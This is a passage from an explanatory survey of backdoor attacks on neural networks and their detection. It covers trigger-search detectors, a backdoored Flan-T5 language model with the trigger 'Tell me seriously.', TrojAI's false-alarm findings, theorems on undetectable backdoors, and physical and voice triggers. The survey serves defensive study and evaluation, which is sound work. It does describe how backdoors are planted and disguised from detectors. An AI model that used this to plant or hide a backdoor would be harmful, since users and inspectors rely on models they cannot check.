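On average, CSO raised the detection rate from 27% to 70%. It also lowered false alarms from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on traffic signs, and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. Each false-alarm rate comes from only ten clean networks, so the true rates are uncertain, but the measured rate fell on all three datasets.

CSO doesn't make every detector reliable. On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged clean networks in 90% of trials without CSO and 72% with it. With so many false alarms, a 100% detection rate on a patch backdoor is weak evidence that the detector can tell backdoored networks from clean ones.

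The weakest results in the table are for image warping, reduced colour depth and triggers that differ for each image. One reason may be that some of these triggers resemble the target class's ordinary features inside the network, so the penalty suppresses part of the trigger too. In a late layer, triggered images with reduced colour depth had an average similarity of 0.63 to the target class's clean images, while those clean images had a similarity of 0.73 to each other. For the blended patch, the corresponding similarities were 0.21 and 0.52. This resemblance doesn't explain the weak result for warping, where the similarity was only 0.33. Yang and colleagues also found much higher detection rates for the warping and image-specific triggers when the attacker poisoned more images.

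They also tried to defeat their own method with a trigger made from the target class's ordinary features. The target class was "dog", and they blended pieces of a dog's face into other images. MM-BD with CSO still detected 90% to 100% of these backdoors. At the strongest blend, where detection was 90%, a person could easily see the dog's features in the poisoned images.

### Language models used as classifiers

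Language models can also work as classifiers, for example by answering "positive" or "negative" when given a film review. Probing them is harder because the input consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't change gradually as pixels can. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are over 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers.

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary words cause a further problem. They trained a small language model, Flan-T5-small, on film reviews. In 0.5% of the data, they added the trigger "Tell me seriously." to negative reviews and relabelled them as positive. The backdoor worked every time, and accuracy on clean reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a model without the backdoor.

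They then added single tokens to reviews and measured how close each token came to changing the label. For a candidate target $t$ and token $z$, the score $M_t(z)$ is the average probability of the true label minus that of the target, so a lower score means the token pushes reviews more strongly toward the target. The best tokens for "positive" were words such as "Effective" and "adept". The trigger word "seriously" ranked only 830th out of about 30,000.

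The scores also made "negative" look like the easier class to reach in the backdoored model, although the attacker had chosen "positive". The best token scored 0.064 for "negative" and 0.241 for "positive". The gap between the classes was 0.177 in that model and 0.222 in the clean one, so an inspector who relied on it would have suspected the clean model more.

Li and colleagues adapted CSO to penalise words that work through their ordinary meaning. The model represents each review as a vector, and adding a token shifts that vector. The penalty $C_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between this shift and the direction from the original review to real reviews of the target class. "Effective" makes a negative review look more like a positive one, so it gets a large penalty. The complete trigger moves the review slightly away from the positive ones, even though it changes the model's prediction.

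The combined score is $J_t(z)=M_t(z)+50\,C_t(z)$. For "Effective" it is $0.241+50\times0.327=16.6$, and for "seriously" it is $0.798+50\times0.100=5.8$. "Effective" fell from 1st place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd. (The published ranks don't follow the formula exactly. "MUST" has a better combined score than "infectious" but a worse rank.)

With the trigger word near the top of the list, the search can build a full trigger one token at a time. Li and colleagues report that the method detects backdoors well and recovers the real triggers accurately on several models and tasks. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, though, an inspector still has to judge whether the best candidate's margin is abnormally large, and a model with only two classes, "positive" and "negative", has just one other class for comparison.

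## Honest models with uneven classes: false alarms and natural weaknesses

A class can have an abnormally large margin or small mask even in a model that nobody has tampered with. The largest body of evidence on such false alarms comes from TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoored models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in 2019. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), calls false positives a major issue throughout.

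### How TrojAI tested detectors

Testers at NIST and other laboratories trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round, the testers told competing teams which of some released models had backdoors, so that the teams could develop detectors, and kept the other models hidden. The teams submitted software that ran on the hidden models without a network connection, so they could not examine those models by hand.

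In TrojAI's early image rounds, the models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or a colour filter over the whole picture. The testers knew that a model that often confuses two classes can look backdoored, so they required high accuracy. They also used adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to cause mistakes. They left out 28,235 models because they were either too inaccurate or surplus. Models on the open market don't have to pass such a filter, so a buyer might see more false alarms than the testers did.

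The programme first called weaknesses in clean models "natural trojans", then switched to "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. Other researchers call them "natural backdoors", but *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses that term for everyday objects in public image collections that could serve as triggers if an attacker relabelled the pictures.

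### Clean models that fooled half the teams

For each of the first 12 rounds, Reese and colleagues took every team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors judged to be backdoored. They found 126 such models among 1,730 clean ones, or 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and between 1% and 3% in the other three.

These shared mistakes suggest that something about the models caused the false alarms, but chance could explain some of the overlap. If four detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of clean models independently, at least two would flag the same clean model about 5% of the time.

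The researchers then checked whether the misjudged models had unusual settings by comparing them, one setting at a time, with 10,000 same-sized random sets of clean models. In round 4, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which tended to be higher in the misjudged models. It stood out again in round 5, where the models classified product reviews as positive or negative. Half of the 36 misjudged models in that round were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used.

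This is suggestive at best. Round 4 had only six misjudged models, and testing many settings at the 5% level will produce some false leads. The patterns were also absent in some rounds, and many models with the same settings were not misjudged. The grocery reviews may have given the models a real weakness, or they may have differed too much from what the detectors were trained on.

A more direct experiment used the traffic-sign models of round 11. The researchers searched for patches that would make each model misclassify signs. Some searches in backdoored models rediscovered the planted trigger, but the other patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. None of these patches with the size and position of a real trigger worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

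Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are real but milder than planted backdoors, and that they did not distort the programme's scores. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 had been wrongly flagged by half the detectors. That left almost no shared false alarms for the patches to explain. A round with 36 misjudged models would have been a better test.

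### Innocent causes of a skew

Two classes may look alike. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean TrojAI model with two classes of blue octagonal signs that differ only in a small central symbol. Neural Cleanse and ABS, another scanner that searches for small patches, both reported a backdoor. The patch ABS found resembled the symbol of the second class. In a clean classifier of ordinary photographs, a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, made the model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

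Uneven class sizes can also cause a skew. Suppose a training set has five trucks for every car, and a blurred photograph looks equally like either. A well-fitted model gives "truck" a probability of 5/6 and chooses that label. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the model will have lower recall for cars and will seem to overuse "truck", as if it were an attacker's target class.

Careless labelling could have the same effect as label flipping, because training depends on the images and labels, whatever the annotators' motives. If honest annotators had labelled as birds the same airplanes that Tolpegin's attackers did, airplane recall would have fallen by the same six points. Random mistakes should spread the damage over more classes. These are inferences from deliberate attacks, however, and honest errors may rarely be so one-sided.

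A model can also rely on a feature that usually accompanies a class but isn't part of it. Reese and colleagues give the example of an aerial photograph classifier that learns to associate football pitches with schools. It may then label a military base with a pitch as a school, and an adversary who knew this could build a pitch on a base to disguise it.

They looked for such weaknesses in a network that sorted satellite images into about 60 classes with 67% accuracy. Within each class, they used the two-proportion z-test to compare error rates by location, month, hour and cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times with a $z$ of −14.3. Even for the most extreme of 288 time windows, chance can't plausibly explain a value that large, unless many images were repeated views of the same few bases. The hour may also be a proxy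 for something else, such as the region in the picture.

The researchers propose scoring each model's weakness by its largest $z$ and checking whether detectors wrongly flag high-scoring models more often, but they have not yet done this. TrojAI showed that clean models have natural weaknesses and that detectors raise false alarms, so it is still unknown how many of those alarms the weaknesses cause.

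### Clean networks that MM-BD flagged

Wang and colleagues deliberately produced false alarms in MM-BD, which looks for a class with an unusually large confidence margin. They trained clean networks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and more images of trucks. MM-BD tolerated a moderate excess of trucks but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe.

They trained each network both normally and with reweighted sampling, which shows the network images from smaller classes more often. They point out that developers commonly do this with uneven data, which should make such false alarms less frequent in practice. But they only plotted the p-values for the two kinds of training and didn't say how much reweighting helped. Reweighting may not remove the problem completely, because showing the same 1,000 cat images more often doesn't add variety.

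The researchers also suggest that imbalance explains why MM-BD flagged 3 of 30 clean traffic-sign networks as backdoored but none of 30 clean CIFAR-100 networks, whose classes are equal in size. That difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.24).

Class imbalance can't account for all of MM-BD's successes. It still detected a backdoor when every class had 4,000 images, including the poisoned ones, with a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-7}$.

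A clean network can produce an even smaller p-value. Wang and colleagues trained one with an extra loss term that rewarded a large margin for trucks. Its accuracy was a normal 91.42%, but its p-value was $1.2\times10^{-11}$. They argue that an honest developer wouldn't use such a term, which is probably true, since they designed it to fool the test.

### EX-RAY: does the patch use the classes' ordinary differences?

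Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to remove false alarms caused by similar classes. It starts with a patch, found by another scanner, that causes the classifier to label images of class $V$ as class $T$. If the patch works by changing the same internal features that normally distinguish $V$ from $T$, EX-RAY classifies it as natural. A patch that works through other features remains suspicious.

To find the distinguishing features, EX-RAY splits the network at one of its later layers. Let $g(x)$ be the features that the first part computes from an image, and let $h$ be the rest of the network. EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask $M$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, such that swapping the masked features between two images also swaps their labels:

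$$h\big(g(x_V)\odot(1-M)+g(x_T)\odot M\big)=T$$
$$h\big(g(x_T)\odot(1-M)+g(x_V)\odot M\big)=V$$

The swap has to work in both directions because a patch can change the label either by adding features of $T$ or by hiding features of $V$. Requiring only the first equation could miss the features the patch hides.

EX-RAY computes one mask, $M_1$, from ordinary images of the two classes. It computes another, $M_2$, from images of $V$ with and without the patch. It calls the patch natural if the masks overlap enough:

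$$\sum_i\min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i})>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. These are invented masks for a network with five features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Overlap with $M_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$, ordinary difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| $M_2$, natural patch | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 of 2.0 |
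| $M_2$, planted trigger | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 of 2.0 |

The natural patch mostly changes features 1 and 2, which already distinguish the classes, so the overlap is 90%, compared with 10% for the planted trigger. Because the search for masks is imperfect, EX-RAY also classifies a patch as natural if each mask can replace the other on more than 80% of images.

Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to the alarms that ABS raised on TrojAI models and on a few networks for ordinary photographs:

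| Models and trigger | Backdoors caught by ABS | Still caught after EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
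| Round 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| Photographs, patch | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but it also discarded up to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had caught. For polygons in round 2, missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78. EX-RAY was still worthwhile on this mix of models, raising overall accuracy from 71% to 88%. On the hidden models of that round, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.89.

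ABS produced so many false alarms partly because the researchers let it search for large patches so that it would miss few backdoors. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, it flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models in round 2. Only 2 of the 72 clean models in that round's hidden set were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The number of clean models that seem to have a natural backdoor therefore depends heavily on how hard a scanner searches for one.

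EX-RAY can keep a false alarm or dismiss a real backdoor. In one clean model, two signs were so similar that almost any disturbance could turn one into the other. The patch that caused the false alarm didn't resemble the ordinary differences between the signs, so EX-RAY didn't dismiss the alarm. In a backdoored model, one sign had a red border and the other a white one, and the trigger happened to be a red polygon. EX-RAY classified the trigger as a natural feature, and an attacker could choose such a trigger on purpose.

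Liu and colleagues also tested a backdoored network disguised by training it to respond to triggered images as it does to real members of the target class. EX-RAY still flagged the network under the strongest disguise that left it usable, but also flagged 65% of 20 clean networks. That disguise also reduced the backdoored network's accuracy on clean images to 82%, compared with 89% under the weakest disguise.

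### When backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but the share among models that people actually download is unknown and presumably much smaller. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and a test detects 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, the test would flag 95 of the 100 with backdoors and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 2% of its alarms (95 of 5,090) would be correct.

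In general, if a share $\pi$ of models have backdoors, and the test has detection rate $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the probability that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

If half the models were backdoored, 95% of the same test's alarms would be right. Real detectors, at their measured rates, would do no better when backdoors are rare. If 1 model in 1,000 were backdoored, fewer than 1% of MM-BD's alarms would be right at the rates it achieved on CIFAR-10. For round 2 polygons, 0.2% of alarms would be right with ABS alone and 2% with EX-RAY added.

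A test that detects 95% of backdoored models would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be right. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. No round in TrojAI's analysis of false alarms had more than 252 clean models.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two such tests with the rates in the example would both wrongly flag only 0.25% of clean models, and about 27% of the models they both flagged would have backdoors. But TrojAI's detectors often misjudged the same clean models, so a second test may help much less than this.

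An alarm is still useful when it is probably false. In the example, it raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 2%, which may justify a closer look at a model that will steer a car but would be a poor reason to accuse the supplier.

### Was the model tampered with, and is it unsafe?

These alarms are arguably not false, because an attacker can exploit a natural weakness too. Someone who wants hummingbirds labelled as juncos can use the 25-pixel patch without touching the training data. Reese and colleagues accept that natural weaknesses can be serious enough to cause concern, even though their patches were less reliable than planted triggers. Cerreta and Costa (2026) showed in *Everyone's a little bit racist* that an outsider who can only submit inputs to a deployed classifier can exploit its existing biases. They call this a backdoor attack, although nobody planted anything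 in the model.

The objection is right about safety, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. Showing that requires evidence of how the weakness got there, such as training records, a comparison with clean models trained on similar data, or the kind of test that EX-RAY performs. To judge safety, an inspector needs to know how reliably the weakness causes mistakes, how easily someone could exploit it, and how much harm the mistakes would do. Cerreta and Costa suggest fairness audits and tests of whether systematic changes to the inputs consistently shift a model's answers, but they didn't run the input tests themselves.

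The two judgements can differ. The network with the artificially large margin for trucks was clean and classified ordinary images normally, so MM-BD's alarm alone was no reason to think it dangerous. The satellite classifier was also clean, but its errors on military bases could make it unsuitable for surveillance.

The remedies differ as well. Evidence of tampering is a reason to distrust everything else from the same supplier. A natural weakness calls for better data or limits on the model's use, and it may be harder to remove. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored networks to resist the patches a scanner had found. In the backdoored networks, the average size of the smallest working patch rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 points. In the clean networks, it rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. This is early evidence from only five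 networks of each kind, but it makes sense, because retraining can remove a planted trigger without removing anything the network uses to tell real birds apart.

Liu and colleagues argue against blaming developers for natural backdoors between similar classes, and suggest publishing measures of class similarity with each model. That would be more useful than deleting the alarms that EX-RAY classifies as natural, because a buyer needs to know if a patch can make the model mistake one road sign for another, whether or not anyone planned it.

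## Backdoors that leave per-class errors unchanged

A backdoored model can have almost the same per-class errors as a clean one, as the digit networks in *BadNets* did. The trigger affects errors on clean data only through side effects, which a careful attacker can make very small.

### How little a rare trigger can change

Suppose an attacker turns a clean model $f$ into a backdoored model $\tilde f$ that gives different labels only on a set of inputs $D$. Let $e$ be the probability that an ordinary input belongs to $D$, and let $s$ be the share of ordinary inputs that belong to class $c$. The error rates for that class can differ only because of its inputs in $D$:

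$$|\text{err}_c(\tilde f)-\text{err}_c(f)|\le P(x\in D\mid y=c)=\frac{P(x\in D,\ y=c)}{s}\le\frac{e}{s}$$

If $e$ is one in a million and the class makes up a tenth of the data, the error rates differ by at most 0.001 percentage points.

A test set will probably contain no images from $D$. Each of $n$ randomly chosen images has probability $e$ of being in $D$, so the chance that the test set includes at least one is at most $ne$, or 1% for 10,000 images. Otherwise, the two models give every test image the same label and their confusion matrices are identical. A test that uses only these labels and flags the clean model 5% of the time can therefore flag the backdoored one at most 6% of the time. An inspector would need about 700,000 images for an even chance of including at least one from $D$, and a single changed label would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

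The bound allows much larger changes when the trigger is common. For example, if 2% of car photographs had the striped backgrounds used against BaFFLe, and cars were a tenth of the data, $e$ would be 0.002. Recall for cars could fall by 2 percentage points, and a test set of 10,000 images would include about 20 of these photographs.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test. They consider a supplier who keeps a secret key, with which anyone can slightly alter an input to change its label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm $A$ can distinguish the supplier's model $\tilde h$ from a model $h$ that honest training would produce:

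$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le\text{negl}(n)$$

An output of 1 means the algorithm raises an alarm. The security parameter $n$ works like the length of a cryptographic key. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if it also holds for algorithms that can read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results of both kinds:

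| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or the planted clique problem is |
| Does seeing triggered inputs help others make new ones? | No | Yes |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and the planted clique problem is to find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random network. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that these problems are hard.

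An efficient algorithm can compute a confusion matrix, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably change the per-class errors of any reasonably common class. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data. A simplified, non-cryptographic version of their backdoor affects an ordinary input with probability $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a million for $n=20$. They suggest values of $n$ such as 2,048.

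The black-box theorem leaves open whether someone reading the weights could find the backdoor. The white-box theorems rule that out, but only for networks much simpler than modern image classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to more kinds of network, using cryptographic methods that are still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

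### A theorem for pre-trained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) presents an attack on ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. The paper defines a classifier as clean if it performs its intended task and has no trigger planted by an attacker. This definition depends only on behaviour, so any classifier that gives the same label as a clean one on every input is also clean.

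Based on this definition, they choose copies of the original network with random noise in some of the final weights as the clean models for their theorem. They prove that no efficient algorithm, even with access to all the weights, can distinguish the backdoored network from these noisy copies with an advantage that stays above a fixed level as the layers get wider. This guarantee is weaker than the cryptographic standard above, which requires the advantage to shrink very quickly.

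The proof assumes that sparse PCA detection is hard. This is the problem of deciding whether random data vary more along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. The proof also assumes that the original network's highest score is at least $\gamma$ above the next on nearly all inputs, and that the noise changes each score by less than $\gamma/2$. The noise then can't change the label on those inputs. In practice, the noisy copies agreed with the originals on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.24 points.

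The backdoored networks differed more. These are averages over ten runs, in per cent:

| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
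| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

Choudhary and colleagues published no per-class errors, but some must have changed. ResNet-18 lost 9.1 points of accuracy on house numbers, so recall must have fallen by at least that much for some digit. The two versions must also disagree on at least 9.1% of ordinary images, so $e$ is far above one in a million.

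An inspector who knew the normal accuracy could have detected many of these backdoors. On house numbers, the noisy copies of ResNet-18 averaged 94.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, far above the backdoored average of 85.2%. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow without limit, but it shows that the guarantee doesn't apply to networks of this size.

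The planted signal was also much stronger than the theorem's condition suggests. The ratio of the signal's variance to the noise's must be small compared with $k\sqrt{\log d/m}$, where $d$ is the layer's width, $k$ is about $\sqrt d$, and $m$ is the number of modified columns of weights. For ResNet-18 this expression is about 17, but the ratio used was between 9,200 and 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the ratio doesn't grow faster than $k$ as layers get wider. But if it grew in proportion to $k$ and $m$ stayed at 10, the expression would match the ratio only at a width of roughly $e^{1{,}760{,}000}$.

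Existing detectors still did poorly. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored networks and 31 of 90 noisy copies. FeatureRE, which searches for triggers in a network's internal features, flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN, which searches both images and features, flagged 28 and 15, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p about 0.02). A labelled test set would often have raised suspicion in these cases.

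An attacker who supplies a model might be able to remove that warning by briefly retraining the model on clean images before delivery. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 ConvNet on about 500 clean images, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, close to the original 80.2%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that ordinary training wouldn't produce the noisy copies. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't reject a harmless network, wherever its weights came from. That is reasonable for judging whether a network is safe. But a buyer might be happy to reject every network with this kind of noise, since an honest supplier has little reason to add it. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that rejects all such networks.

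Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. They tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and attacked classes. The change in overall clean accuracy ranged from a 1-point gain to a 9-point loss, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. In five of the 16 combinations, the same trigger worked at least 80% of the time on the clean network, so the attacker was partly exploiting a natural weakness.

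### Poisoned data gives the attacker less control

These attackers control the weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who only poisons the data has much less control over side effects, which is why BaFFLe and DistScan could often find traces on clean images. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing methods can find its traces inside a network.

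The $e/s$ bound is also less useful here. It compares a backdoored model with a clean one that assigns the same label to almost every input, but poisoning changes the whole training run, and even two clean runs can produce models that disagree on far more than one image in a million. The bound applies only to final labels, so a backdoor could satisfy it and still change the weak predictions that DistScan counts or the mask sizes that Neural Cleanse measures.

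Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on how well a backdoor planted with poisoned labels can be hidden. The model learns the rule for which inputs count as triggered only from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the attacker's training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning can't plant it. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. Attack success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

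However, the defender must already have labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer with only clean data lacks. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) propose averaging a model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, an input and its triggered version get nearly the same output. The averaged model stays accurate if the true answers vary smoothly, but adding more noise reduces its accuracy. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Further training may not help either, because they also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes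 it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which works whether or not there are germs on them. One of their methods applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender queries the model at random points on a line through a suspicious input and extrapolates to that input, then repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

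For example, suppose the correct answer is $2x+1$, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 at $x=3$. The model still answers 3 at $x=1$ and 5 at $x=2$, and the line through these points gives the correct answer of 7 at $x=3$. With more dimensions, the defender has to choose the points so that each one looks like an ordinary random input on its own. The attacker can't corrupt many such inputs without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can check.

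The guarantee holds for any backdoor, but the conditions are strict. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ with $n$ input numbers, the model must already be within $\delta/20n$ of the correct answer on most inputs. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 numbers, that margin is about 61,000 times smaller than $\delta$. The researchers also prove results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs fit any of these cases, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence for practical defences.

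*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a related setting, where the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. It proves that efficient defence is impossible in this setting if the possible models are complex enough for their workings to be hidden.

Removing backdoors works inconsistently in practice. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, 20 passes of retraining reduced the attack success rate for ResNet-18 on house numbers from 80.4% to 3.1%, but left the rate above 99% for two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. *TARE* (2026), which uses never-poisoned networks as a comparison, likewise found that whether removal succeeded depended on the setting as well as the defence.

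### What a clean per-class table supports

An inspector can use a per-class table to bound how often a model makes mistakes on inputs like those in the test. If the model correctly labels 1,000 randomly chosen stop signs, the inspector can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of such signs. The model could stay within that bound and still misread every stop sign with a yellow square, if only one sign in a million carried one. The attacker can put a square on any sign, so the square's rarity in the test data offers no protection. Adding yellow squares to the test images would expose that backdoor, but might miss one triggered by a flower.

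Passing the test is therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor with a very rare trigger. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has such a backdoor, and a per-class test flags 5% of clean models. With 10,000 images, the bound allows the test to flag at most 6% of backdoored models. At that rate, a model that passes has a 0.099% chance of being backdoored, compared with 0.1% before the test.

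## Face recognition and spam filters: when one class carries privilege or high cost

A face recogniser that controls a door opens it for anyone it labels as an authorised person, so an attacker would choose such a person as the target class. The attacker usually can't edit the camera's picture, so the trigger has to be something the attacker can wear, such as a bandana or sunglasses. These are far more common than the one-in-a-million triggers that leave a confusion matrix unchanged, so ordinary people may set off the backdoor by accident.

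### Triggers that people wear

In 2020, researchers tested this with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and earrings. They took photographs of volunteers wearing an object, relabelled them as another person (the target class), and retrained existing face recognisers on a mix of these and correctly labelled photographs. Networks trained without the relabelled photographs were 99% to 100% accurate.

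In one experiment, the classifier had to recognise 75 people and the attacker could supply photographs of only ten of them. The attacker poisoned a quarter of those photographs, and the target was one of the other 65 people. The researchers trained five networks per object, each with a different target. In a separate test with ten targets per object, they ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for unusually small masks, on the backdoored networks.

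| Trigger | Attack success rate (± spread between targets) | Networks flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% ± 0 | 10% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 99% ± 1 | 0% |
| Bandana | 98% ± 0 | 0% |
| Tattoo outline | 97% ± 2 | 0% |
| Dots | 85% ± 12 | 60% |
| White tape | 68% ± 8 | 30% |

The choice of target class made no difference to the attack success rate when the trigger was sunglasses or a bandana. It mattered a good deal for dots, where it also seems to have affected whether Neural Cleanse flagged the backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged the least reliable triggers most often. It is known to miss large triggers, which may explain the results for sunglasses and the bandana, but size is less likely to explain those for the tattoos, which were only about as big as earrings.

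The table omits earrings because they worked much worse as triggers. The recognisers rely on features of the face, and earrings hang beside it. On one network, earrings in their usual place had a 69% attack success rate, and clean accuracy fell to 91%. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the success rate was 99% and clean accuracy was 100%.

When the earring networks misclassified clean photographs, they tended to assign them the target label. The researchers think that the networks couldn't make much use of the earrings and instead associated the poisoned volunteers' facial features with the target. This is discouraging for an inspector, because the earring backdoor skewed the confusion matrix but worked badly, while the sunglasses backdoor worked every time and left clean accuracy at 100%.

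Even when a physical trigger works, similar objects can reveal the backdoor by activating it too. The researchers photographed people in 26 common accessories and counted how often each one activated the backdoors. When the trigger was a bandana, more than half of the accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that did so most often. When the trigger was sunglasses, the accessories activated it 20% of the time on average.

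The sunglasses did better because three of the ten volunteers wore glasses in their clean photographs, so the networks had learned that glasses alone don't identify the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses they tried activated the backdoor every time. An attacker can produce the same effect deliberately. Adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced the false activations but didn't eliminate them.

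Medical images show a similar pattern. *StealthMark* (2026) planted backdoors in networks that outline structures in scans, to prove ownership. When the trigger was a black edge, which scans can contain naturally, over 40% of clean images activated the backdoor. With a text trigger, only about one in 80,000 clean images did so on one of the networks.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used one person's natural voice as the backdoor trigger for speech recognisers. In one recogniser, the backdoor activated on 90.2% of that person's new recordings and 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. In a test covering many people, an average that low could still hide one person who activates the backdoor every time.

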